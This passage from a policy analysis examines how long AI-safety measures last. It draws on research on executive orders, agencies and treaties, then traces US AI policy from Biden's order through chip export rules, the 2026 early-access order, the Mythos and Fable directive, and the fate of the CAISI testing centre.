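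Averages since 1937 may also understate how readily presidents now revoke their predecessors' orders. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year. Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's when he took office in 2009, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's in 2017. Trump's mass revocation of Biden's orders in January 2025 was far larger.

Revoking a policy sometimes comes too late to undo its effects. In 2015 Obama recalled certain military equipment, including tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers, that the Defense Department had given to local police. Police forces returned it within six months, and the department destroyed most of it because storage was expensive. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but he could not return the equipment that had been destroyed.

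Cases like this led to Lowande and Poznansky's main argument. They classified about 41% of orders as having hard-to-reverse results, because the orders released, moved, altered or assigned government property or staff. Presidents had revoked 21% of these, compared with 30% of the rest. A later president gains little by cancelling an order whose work is already done. Orders with hard-to-reverse results were the majority until the early 1950s but have made up only about one in five since the Reagan administration. Their share fell as presidents increasingly used orders to set rules and start policy processes, which a successor can stop.

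An AI order that tells agencies to write guidance is easy to reverse completely. An order that pays for a laboratory or publishes a dangerous-capability test has effects that remain after it is cancelled. Permanent effects can also work against safety, since a government could never take back a dangerous model's weights after releasing them to the public.

An order can also outlast its usefulness. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 old orders in a single document, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's original data. His White House described them as "obsolete or inactive". A dataset would count each one as a surviving policy until 1986 and as a repeal afterwards, although revoking them probably changed very little.

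### Agencies and programmes are not immortal

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of the 175 federal agencies that he identified as existing in 1923, or about 85%, still existed in 1973. But he compared only those two dates, so he missed any agency created after 1923 and closed before 1973. His starting group also included agencies that had already outlasted weaker ones from the same period.

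David Lewis avoided this problem in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) by following American agencies from their creation. Of those created between 1946 and 1997, 62% had ended by 1997. He identified political turnover as one of the main causes, since an agency was more likely to end once power passed from the people who had set it up to people who disliked it.

In *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), Daniel Carpenter and David Lewis found that the risk of termination for the same agencies rose at first, peaked about five years after an agency's creation, and then declined. The common belief that an agency becomes safer with age therefore held only after about the first five years. They attribute this pattern to the time politicians need to learn whether an agency is worth keeping, and to the cost of closing one. They also found fewer terminations under divided government,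 which fits the idea that a policy is safer when more people can block a change.

Congress also ends programmes that it has written into law. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, in *After Enactment* (2010), followed federal domestic programmes from 1971 to 2003. They found that Congress was more likely to end or cut a programme when its partisan make-up had changed since it created the programme. A statute therefore protects a programme somewhat, but less than the number of steps needed for repeal might suggest. Congress can also cut a programme's funding without changing the law.

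Money probably explains part of the contrast with state referendums. An agency or a spending programme needs new funds regularly, so politicians have to revisit it whether or not the public is interested. A rule on private companies can stay in force for decades without another vote. If that is right, fading attention would protect a reporting duty on AI developers better than it would protect a testing institute, even if Congress created both in the same law.

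Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan argued in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008) that later Congresses are more likely to amend laws that were complex or divisive when they passed. Many AI laws are complex, so nobody can be sure how they will work, and also divisive, so their opponents have a reason to try to change them.

International bodies have a similar record. In *Death of International Organizations* (2020), Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that more than a third of intergovernmental organisations in her data from 1815 to 2015 had ended. In a follow-up, *What Kills International Organisations?* (2021), she identified shocks such as wars and economic crises as a leading cause. Organisations were more vulnerable to these shocks if they were new, had few members or lacked a strong central structure.

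Counting formal endings misses organisations that still exist but have stopped doing much. Julia Gray, in *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), looked for signs of work among international economic organisations. She judged that a little over half were functioning, about 10% were dead, and about 38% were "zombies", which still operated in some form but made little progress towards their goals.

### Three safeguards with different fates

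Large datasets show which kinds of policy tend to end, but they reveal little about how a particular policy survives or collapses. Three safeguards against technological dangers had very different histories.

The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, began modestly. In 1987 governments agreed that industrial countries would halve their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals found in refrigerators and aerosol cans, by 1998. They also agreed on a process to strengthen the treaty. Expert panels review the evidence at least every four years. Member countries can then vote to speed up the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers, and a two-thirds majority binds even those that voted against. Only adding a new chemical needs separate ratification.

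They used this procedure almost at once. In 1990 they replaced the planned halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. In 2016 they extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, which do little harm to the ozone layer but warm the climate. Countries have now phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls.

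Tightening the Montreal Protocol was easier because some of the affected companies stood to profit. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised in 1988 to stop making them and had substitutes to sell. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members with their costs. By the time the targets became demanding, many of the companies and countries that had to meet them had reasons to support the treaty.

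Some producers still violated the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 a team led by the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. Compliance could be restored because scientists can measure CFCs in the air without anyone's permission, but no comparable instrument can detect an AI developer skipping a safety test.

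The rules on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, became weaker over time, and many of their original supporters were content with the change. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause some of these experiments because they might create dangerous microbes. Scientists met at Asilomar, California, the following February to discuss how to resume safely. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for the researchers it funded. These banned some experiments and required containment for others, with stricter measures for riskier work.

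From 1978 the NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages, and by the early 1980s most routine experiments needed little special containment. Researchers had gathered evidence that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly outside the laboratory. In one set of experiments, bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. If the danger was smaller than scientists had feared, loosening the restrictions reduced safety only a little.

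The historian Susan Wright was less satisfied, arguing in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the interests of biologists and a growing biotechnology industry shaped which hazards received attention and how quickly controls were relaxed. The experts who judged the risk were often the people who wanted to do the experiments. Her objection is hard to dismiss, although the absence of a known disaster in the following decades counts in favour of the relaxation. AI developers have a similar conflict of interest when they report that a capability is less dangerous than expected, so outsiders would need to see the evidence themselves before treating a weaker safeguard as a response to better knowledge of the risk.

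Parts of the system lasted after the original fear faded. Universities still run the local biosafety committees that the guidelines require. The NIH's national advisory committee later reviewed proposals for human gene therapy, and in 2019 the agency renamed it and broadened its job to advising on emerging biotechnologies. This repurposing left the government with a body to consult about new biological techniques.

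Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow had far more formal protection but still broke down. The US Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, by 88 votes to 2 in 1972. President George W. Bush withdrew the US from it in 2002, after giving the required six months' notice, without a vote in Congress. Russia abandoned another arms treaty, START II, the next day. A president could withdraw from a treaty that had needed the approval of two thirds of the Senate, so how hard a safeguard is to adopt can be a poor guide to how hard it is to remove.

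The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. The United States began publicly accusing Russia of violations in 2014 and withdrew in 2019. Withdrawal did not bring back the destroyed missiles, but it left both countries free to build new ones.

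New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin used in 2021. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. The treaty remained legally in force, without most of its means of verification, until it expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in place.

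The ozone treaty benefited from conditions outside its design, including affordable substitutes for CFCs and the absence of military rivalry over them. But its structure also made it more durable than an agreement between two nuclear rivals, which ends if either one leaves. If one of the ozone treaty's nearly 200 parties leaves, the rest can continue and restrict trade with it. An AI agreement between only the United States and China would have the same weakness as a two-party nuclear agreement. One with many members would be harder to negotiate but could survive a departure.

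### What carries over to AI

State ballot measures often last because people forget about them. AI policy has been getting more attention each year, and by November 2026 it was a major issue for many American voters. If Freitas-Groff is right about attention, supporters of AI rules cannot count on the neglect that has kept other policies in place.

Attention could lead to a rule being strengthened or weakened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that legislators have a 2% chance of reopening a little-known rule in any year and a 30% chance of reopening a prominent one. The chance that they leave a rule alone for ten years is then 82% for the little-known rule and 3% for the prominent one. If they are as likely to strengthen a rule as to weaken it, attention makes the result less predictable but no worse on average. A serious AI accident would probably make strengthening more likely, while a recession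 or a fear of falling behind China might make weakening more likely.

Patashnik argued that reforms become more vulnerable to the organised interests that lost from them when public attention fades, which is almost the opposite of Freitas-Groff's conclusion. Both can be right, because the effect of neglect depends on whether a policy has determined opponents. A policy without them stays in place, but a rich industry that pays for a policy every year stays interested in it and has a better chance of removing it once everyone else loses interest. Rules that hold back AI products fit Patashnik's account better, though a requirement to publish a short safety report may be cheap enough to fit Freitas-Groff's.

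Freitas-Groff found hints of less persistence for taxes and federal legislation, where a proposal that fails often passes later in a weaker form. Legislators can bargain over many details of AI laws, such as computing thresholds, fines and starting dates. A close win on an AI law may therefore secure less than one on a simple yes-or-no policy, because a defeat might have led to a compromise with much of the same rule.

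The difference in timescale is a larger problem for the comparison. A state policy can keep doing good for a century, but a law defined by today's AI models may stop mattering much sooner. Freitas-Groff himself has suggested that policies now last so long that technological change could limit their effects more than politics does. An advantage that takes 50 years to halve is almost irrelevant for AI, because supporters need to know whether a rule will work over the next few years. The most capable systems change within months, and nobody has yet settled how to control them.

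That makes the short-run findings more useful than the famous long-run ones. The land campaigners returned to the ballot within a year, and a new president can revoke an executive order in the first weeks of the term. If Carpenter and Lewis are right, agencies are most likely to be terminated at about age five. CAISI will reach that age in late 2028, around the time of the next presidential election.

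## US executive orders and chip export rules after the change of president

Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months, but Trump could not cancel everything that officials had done under it. The order set federal agencies about 150 tasks, by a count at Stanford University. According to *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, Biden's administration reported at the end of 2024 that agencies had met their goals, apart from a few deadlines in 2025. Some of that work was finished and in use, but the parts that still depended on the president's instruction were easy to stop.

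### What became of the work under Biden's order

The order's most direct demand on companies was that developers of the most powerful models tell the government when they trained one, how they protected it from theft and how it performed in safety tests. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents require information from industry. In January 2024 the White House said the Commerce Department was already collecting this information. That September the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, and estimated it would cover no more than 15 companies.

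Commerce had not finished the rule when Biden left office, so the duty lost its presidential backing before it became a regulation. A finished regulation would have slowed the new administration, because repealing one normally requires notice, public comment and reasons that will stand up in court, but it probably would not have saved the duty for long. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could try to impose the same duty again, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act.

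Finished work was safer, such as the guidance on the risks of generative AI that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2024. Companies could keep using it whatever happened to the order. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers computing power and data, also continued. In June 2026 Trahan and Obernolte proposed writing it into statute, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Researchers who use the programme would notice at once if it closed, but few people would be aware that safety reports had stopped arriving at the Commerce Department.

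Biden's officials drew up rules under which federally funded laboratories would buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. In May 2025 Trump gave his science office 90 days to revise or replace those rules and asked for stricter enforcement. The deadline passed in August without a replacement, so the safeguard lost force even though Trump wanted it.

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which required his advisers on science, AI and national security to review every policy, regulation and "other action" that agencies had taken under Biden's order. According to the text in the Federal Register, the advisers were to look for anything that conflicted with, or might hinder, a policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind what the advisers found, as far as the law allowed.

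Until an agency could finish a repeal, it had to grant every exemption that the existing rules permitted. An agency could therefore stop applying a rule long before formally repealing it. Trump did not require the advisers to publish their findings, so it is hard for anyone outside government to say how much the review removed.

Trump singled out two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. One covered how agencies use AI and the other how they buy it. OMB had 60 days to revise them and issued replacements in April 2025, slightly late. Agencies no longer have to notify people or let them opt out, but most of the structure stayed. Each agency kept its chief AI officer. OMB merged Biden's separate categories for AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety into a single "high-impact" category. Agencies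 must still test these systems before using them.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, saw the new memoranda as a sign that both parties shared the same ideals for government AI, though it had serious doubts about how agencies would carry them out. This guidance remained mostly intact after a hostile review that targeted it by name. One likely reason is that it applied to the government's own conduct and placed little burden on AI developers. Another is that Trump had asked for "trustworthy" AI in government during his first term.

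### The reasons for the reversal

The revocation was predictable, because Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Trump wrote in Executive Order 14179 that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", but he did not identify a requirement that had delayed a product.

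The complaint about ideology fits the order's sections on civil rights and discrimination better than its requirement to report safety tests. The complaint about burden is also weak, because the reporting duty would have covered 15 companies at most. Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026) calls Biden's approach "light-touch" and says that it fell short of what many experts wanted. A better argument for repeal is that reporting might have turned into licensing without a vote in Congress, because a government that collects test results may come to expect good ones before it lets a company release a model.

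Trump also amended or revoked Biden orders whose aims he shared. In his last week in office, Biden signed one order on building data centres and another on cybersecurity, which included research on AI for defending computer systems. The law firm Wiley noted that Trump left both in place on his first day. In June 2025 Trump amended the cybersecurity order, keeping parts of it, and in July he revoked the data-centre order and issued his own on the same subject. He wanted data centres at least as much as Biden did, so the policy of encouraging them continued.

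### Why the lists of government AI uses lasted

The public inventories of federal AI systems have been much less contentious. Trump created them in December 2020, weeks before he left office, and Biden kept them. Congress wrote them into law in the Advancing American AI Act, part of the annual defence bill that Biden signed on 23 December 2022. By the time Trump returned, the law required the inventories he had created.

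The statute does not fully explain why the inventories lasted. Between January 2021 and December 2022 they rested only on an executive order from the president Biden had just defeated, and they survived that change of party too. They also had no obvious opponents, since a list of the government's own software does not delay anyone's product. The statute may have protected them more from neglect than from repeal. Congress imposed the duty for only five years, so it will lapse around the beginning of 2028 unless Congress renews it.

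The inventories have lasted a long time, but compliance has been poorer than that suggests. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of 45 federal AI requirements that could confirm the implementation of fewer than 40% of them from public records. Agencies have since reported more of their AI uses, listing over 1,700 in December 2024, more than twice as many as the year before.

A longer inventory of AI systems does not necessarily make anyone safer. Someone who loses a benefit because of a faulty system may be able to find that system in an inventory, but the inventory gives them no right to challenge the decision. Gaikwad and colleagues warn that legislators who see inventories and published plans may conclude that AI is already under control, a risk they call "legitimacy before protection". They present this as a risk to test and have not shown that it happens. If it does, inventories and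 plans that last because they are harmless could make more useful protections harder to obtain.

### Chip exports, loosened and tightened

US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, introduced in October 2022, have much stronger supporters and opponents than the inventories do. Supporters hope to limit China's military and reduce the number of developers able to train dangerous models. Nvidia, the leading chipmaker, loses sales because of the restrictions, and opponents argue that they help Chinese rivals such as Huawei. People dispute whether the controls reduce AI risk overall, but some supporters favour them for that reason.

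A week before leaving office, Biden's administration tried to extend the controls to most of the world. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025. The rule sorted countries into groups with different access to chips. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), another Wiley briefing, explains that companies would also have needed a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. BIS would normally have refused applications except for exports to 18 friendly countries and territories, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan.

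On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites the burden on American companies and the offence to "dozens of countries" that the rule had placed in a second tier. The second objection is serious even for supporters of strict controls, because the United States needs those governments' help to catch smugglers.

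The rule remained law, but the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told his staff not to enforce it. BIS promised to publish a formal rescission and a replacement later, and both took 18 months. The formal repeal therefore dates from November 2026, well after BIS had stopped enforcing the rule.

The delay left a gap in which Chinese companies could not buy the best chips but could apparently rent them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). When BIS withdrew the Diffusion Rule, it warned about letting Chinese developers train models on American chips. Companies seem not to have treated the warning as a ban, and data centres serving Chinese customers multiplied.

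In December 2025 the administration went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. These included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies.

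None of the approved chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia later said that it had halted H200 shipments to China. The approvals loosened the controls greatly on paper but may have given Chinese developers little, partly because their own government had been discouraging purchases of American chips. That protection is fragile because Beijing could change its policy without US agreement.

BIS closed much of the rental gap with an interim rule released on 16 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide if it knows that the centre gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation.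 An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H200s. Chips already installed abroad may need a new authorisation if the data centre changes its customers. The rule also requires licences for certain chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule.

The new rule has weak points. BIS announced that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes as evidence of a split inside the government. The law firm also questions whether BIS has the authority to regulate rented computing. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill to give it that authority. A data-centre company could cite both in a lawsuit against BIS. BIS now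 maintains that supplying chips for this purpose has been illegal since 2023, which companies that followed its earlier advice are likely to resent.

Congress may soon make some of the controls harder to undo. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval was needed, agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation above the H200, for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues described a version circulating in November as a permanent ban. The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad, and the Match Act would restrict sales of the machines that make them.

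As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text of the defence bill, and both chambers still had to vote on it. The House passed its version by 219 to 206 in July, a week after a Senate vote to open debate failed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Still, Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, which is why legislators attach other measures to it.

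A year earlier Nvidia, with help from the White House, had persuaded Congress to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill. In late October 2026 a scandal broke over Huang's relationship with a former executive of a Singapore customer under investigation for smuggling chips to China. Politicians in both parties turned against the company, and Nvidia itself began requiring some foreign customers to use location-tracking software, after an industry group it belonged to had said chip tracking might be unworkable. The scandal helped the bills more than a year of experience with the controls had. The bills may change less than they appear to, because Trump already says that China should not have Blackwell chips. They would mainly constrain his successor, and Trump himself if he changed his mind.

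In August 2023 Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese companies working on chips, quantum computing and AI. Trump kept them, and in December 2025 he signed a defence act that put them into statute. According to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026), Congress also added hypersonic systems and high-performance computing to the list, extended the limits from China to five more countries, and authorised $150 million to run them. Biden's Diffusion Rule restricted American business too, but it also burdened sales to friendly countries, while the investment limits burdened dealings with a rival. That difference probably explains why the limits lasted and the rule did not better than their legal form does.

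### Oversight returns under the same president

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to a model called Mythos. The company withheld it from the public because it could find and exploit serious flaws in the software that banks, hospitals and governments use. Officials who had shown little interest in testing AI models began drafting an executive order to get early access to them.

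A draft of the executive order on vetting top AI models would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while companies wanted 14, Geo News reports. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, called to warn that the order would slow American companies down. Trump told reporters he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). Twelve days after the cancellation, he signed a version with a 30-day limit.

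Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of what a model can do in cyberattacks. If a developer chooses to share such a model early, the government helps select the other trusted partners that receive it. The order contains no criteria for choosing those partners, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026).

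This is narrower than Biden's reporting duty, because it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was useless for hacking. It goes further in another respect, because officials who have the model can run their own tests, whereas Biden's duty gave them the results of tests the company had designed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the order "gets the balance right". Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the order but wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous releases.

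Ten days later, the government used something close to that power. On 12 June, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public, was the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Anthropic switched both off for all customers to ensure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, a problem it considered narrow.

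National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected partners use Mythos again, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026), and on 30 June he lifted the remaining restrictions. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, as quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

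The June order had deliberately not authorised such approval. But it did not limit the government's powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department already had export controls. The same administration had dropped the Diffusion Rule, which would have applied to every model above a published threshold, and then controlled two models from one company by letter.

Whether the episode counts as safety oversight depends partly on why the government acted. Amazon and other companies had warned officials that users could bypass the models' safeguards, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), and Lutnick lifted the ban after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them. That supports the official explanation, but the administration was also in court with Anthropic at the time over the Pentagon's decision to label the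 company a "supply chain risk". Without published criteria, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the government was responding to a danger or pressuring a company it disliked, and the next official to use the power may have worse motives.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 was also voluntary. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had made Biden a similar promise in July 2023, when they agreed to let outsiders test their models before release.

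### How much of the lost oversight came back

The US government went more than 16 months, from January 2025 to June 2026, without a presidential order on getting early information about dangerous models. The current order serves some of the same purposes as the earlier one, but by different means.

| Measure | Can a developer refuse? | What brings a model under it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
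| Biden's reporting duty (2023) | No | Computing power used in training | The president |
| Early-access order (June 2026) | Yes | Skill at cyberattacks | The president |
| Directive on Mythos and Fable (June 2026) | No | The Commerce Department's view of national security | The Commerce Department |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Yes | Its developer signed the accord | Any company, for itself |

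The best case for calling this a recovery is that the president who revoked Biden's order came to want much of what it had provided. *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* (2026), a Mondaq article by lawyers, describes a "notable evolution" from his earlier emphasis on deregulation. If one alarming model can change the mind of an administration this hostile to regulation, later governments may also restore oversight as models become more dangerous, and lost gains would tend to return when they were most needed.

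Nobody had defended the old reporting duty well enough to keep it. The June order came about because Mythos changed what officials thought they stood to lose. This process differs from a ratchet, and it works only for dangers that people notice before they do serious harm. Anthropic found Mythos's abilities first and chose to hold the model back. A less careful developer might have released it, and would have had no duty to report its tests to the government.

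The new measures are as easy to undo as the old one. Trump almost abandoned the June order after a phone call, and he or a successor could revoke it with a one-sentence order. The power behind the Mythos directive is more durable because it comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which only Congress can repeal. But the Act does not oblige any official to use that power, so the threat of a ban could last for decades while actual bans depended on who was Commerce Secretary. Trahan and Obernolte's draft bill, released two days after the June order, would create a firmer duty by requiring large developers to report critical safety incidents. The government would receive these reports only after something had gone wrong, whereas Biden's reporting requirement covered tests.

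The oversight of 2026 is therefore better described as a new policy that happens to restore one function of the old one by letting the government learn about a dangerous model early. Unlike Biden's reporting duty, it could also win defenders among the organisations it helps. Under the June order, agencies are supposed to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including access to the covered models where appropriate. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), promotes the order largely as protection for critical infrastructure. If those organisations come to rely on early access to find flaws in their systems, they will have a reason to object when a president tries to take it away. The trusted partners will have one too, although some may also want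 to keep the list of partners short.

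## The American and British AI safety institutes after renaming

The June order assigned the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models need early scrutiny, although CAISI had been testing unreleased models since the Biden administration. Some officials complained that the order assigned CAISI's work to a new group, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 2026 Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times. By then, CAISI had continued through changes of president and name and the removal of a director. Its British counterpart also changed its name in 2025 but kept its funding and public role.

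### Founded by one party, renamed by another

Britain's institute started with more money than the American one. In 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government gave a new taskforce on advanced AI an initial £100 million, then turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The Biden administration announced the American institute the same week and placed it inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Neither government established its institute by statute or gave it the power to block the release of an AI model.

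The American institute was small but hired well. In April 2024, FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* reported that its first leaders included Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's team on language model alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). That month the United States and Britain also agreed that their institutes would work together. OpenAI and Anthropic later agreed to let the American institute test their models before release, according to CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role*. Elizabeth Kelly, the director who reached those agreements, left in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump returned to office.

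In both countries, a party that had not founded the institute renamed it. Peter Kyle, technology secretary in Britain's new Labour government, announced that the AI Security Institute would focus on serious dangers such as weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would have a new team on criminal misuse and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, but dropping bias was a change for anyone who had hoped it would tackle discrimination.

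The American change went further. Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* cites a Wired report, published months before the renaming, that managers had told the institute's staff to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". With the renaming in June 2025, the centre became industry's main contact in government. Lutnick also asked it to look for "malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

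### CAISI kept testing but lost its public voice

CAISI's testing grew after the renaming. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which built on earlier partnerships. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can learn what a model could do for someone who bypassed them. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

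The centre also took on new work in March 2026, when it agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, assess AI tools for other agencies. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) describes plans for guidelines on testing a system before an agency deploys it and for measuring its performance afterwards. This work may help agencies choose software, but it has little to do with whether a new model could help someone make a weapon.

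Most of the technical capacity survived too. Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026, when Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described the centre's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. By November the Associated Press had reported departures, without saying how many.

The losses began in April 2026, when the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director of CAISI. He left after officials realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The administration was in a dispute with the company at the time. Burns's previous job did create a possible conflict of interest in testing models from Anthropic or its rivals, but a rule on which tests he could take part in would have dealt with that.

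His successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce official said everyone had understood the appointment as temporary, and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. By November it had not named one, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was running the centre alongside his main job.

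In May the Commerce Department took the announcement of the three testing agreements off its website. White House officials had asked for its removal while they finished the June order, according to the Journal's sources. The removal did not cancel the agreements, and CAISI went on testing models. But outsiders had to find copies elsewhere to learn which companies had agreed to tests.

The June halt to publication did more damage. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who told CAISI to stop issuing its assessments while agencies carried out Trump's order. A report on how a model breaks into computer systems could help attackers, so it is reasonable to leave out the dangerous details, but that risk doesn't explain a general halt. Without public results, researchers cannot check CAISI's methods, and a developer can ignore a bad result without embarrassment.

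Some publication continued. On 17 July CAISI released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. NIST found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in the comparison. After the change to CAISSI, the centre also published guidance on preparing for incidents while training and evaluating models. The Associated Press therefore overstated the halt when it reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The more worrying possibility is that the centre publishes selectively, since weaknesses in a Chinese model do not embarrass officials in Washington, but one report is not enough to establish a pattern.

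CAISI has had the least influence on the most important decisions. Its staff seem to have tested Mythos days before the government restricted it, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision, and described a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI also played only a minor role when the government delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In July the White House left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a new initiative to coordinate reports of software flaws across federal agencies, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

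The October plan would move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre, according to a Commerce official's account in The Information, which Reuters relayed. If so, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI when he told it to stop publishing.

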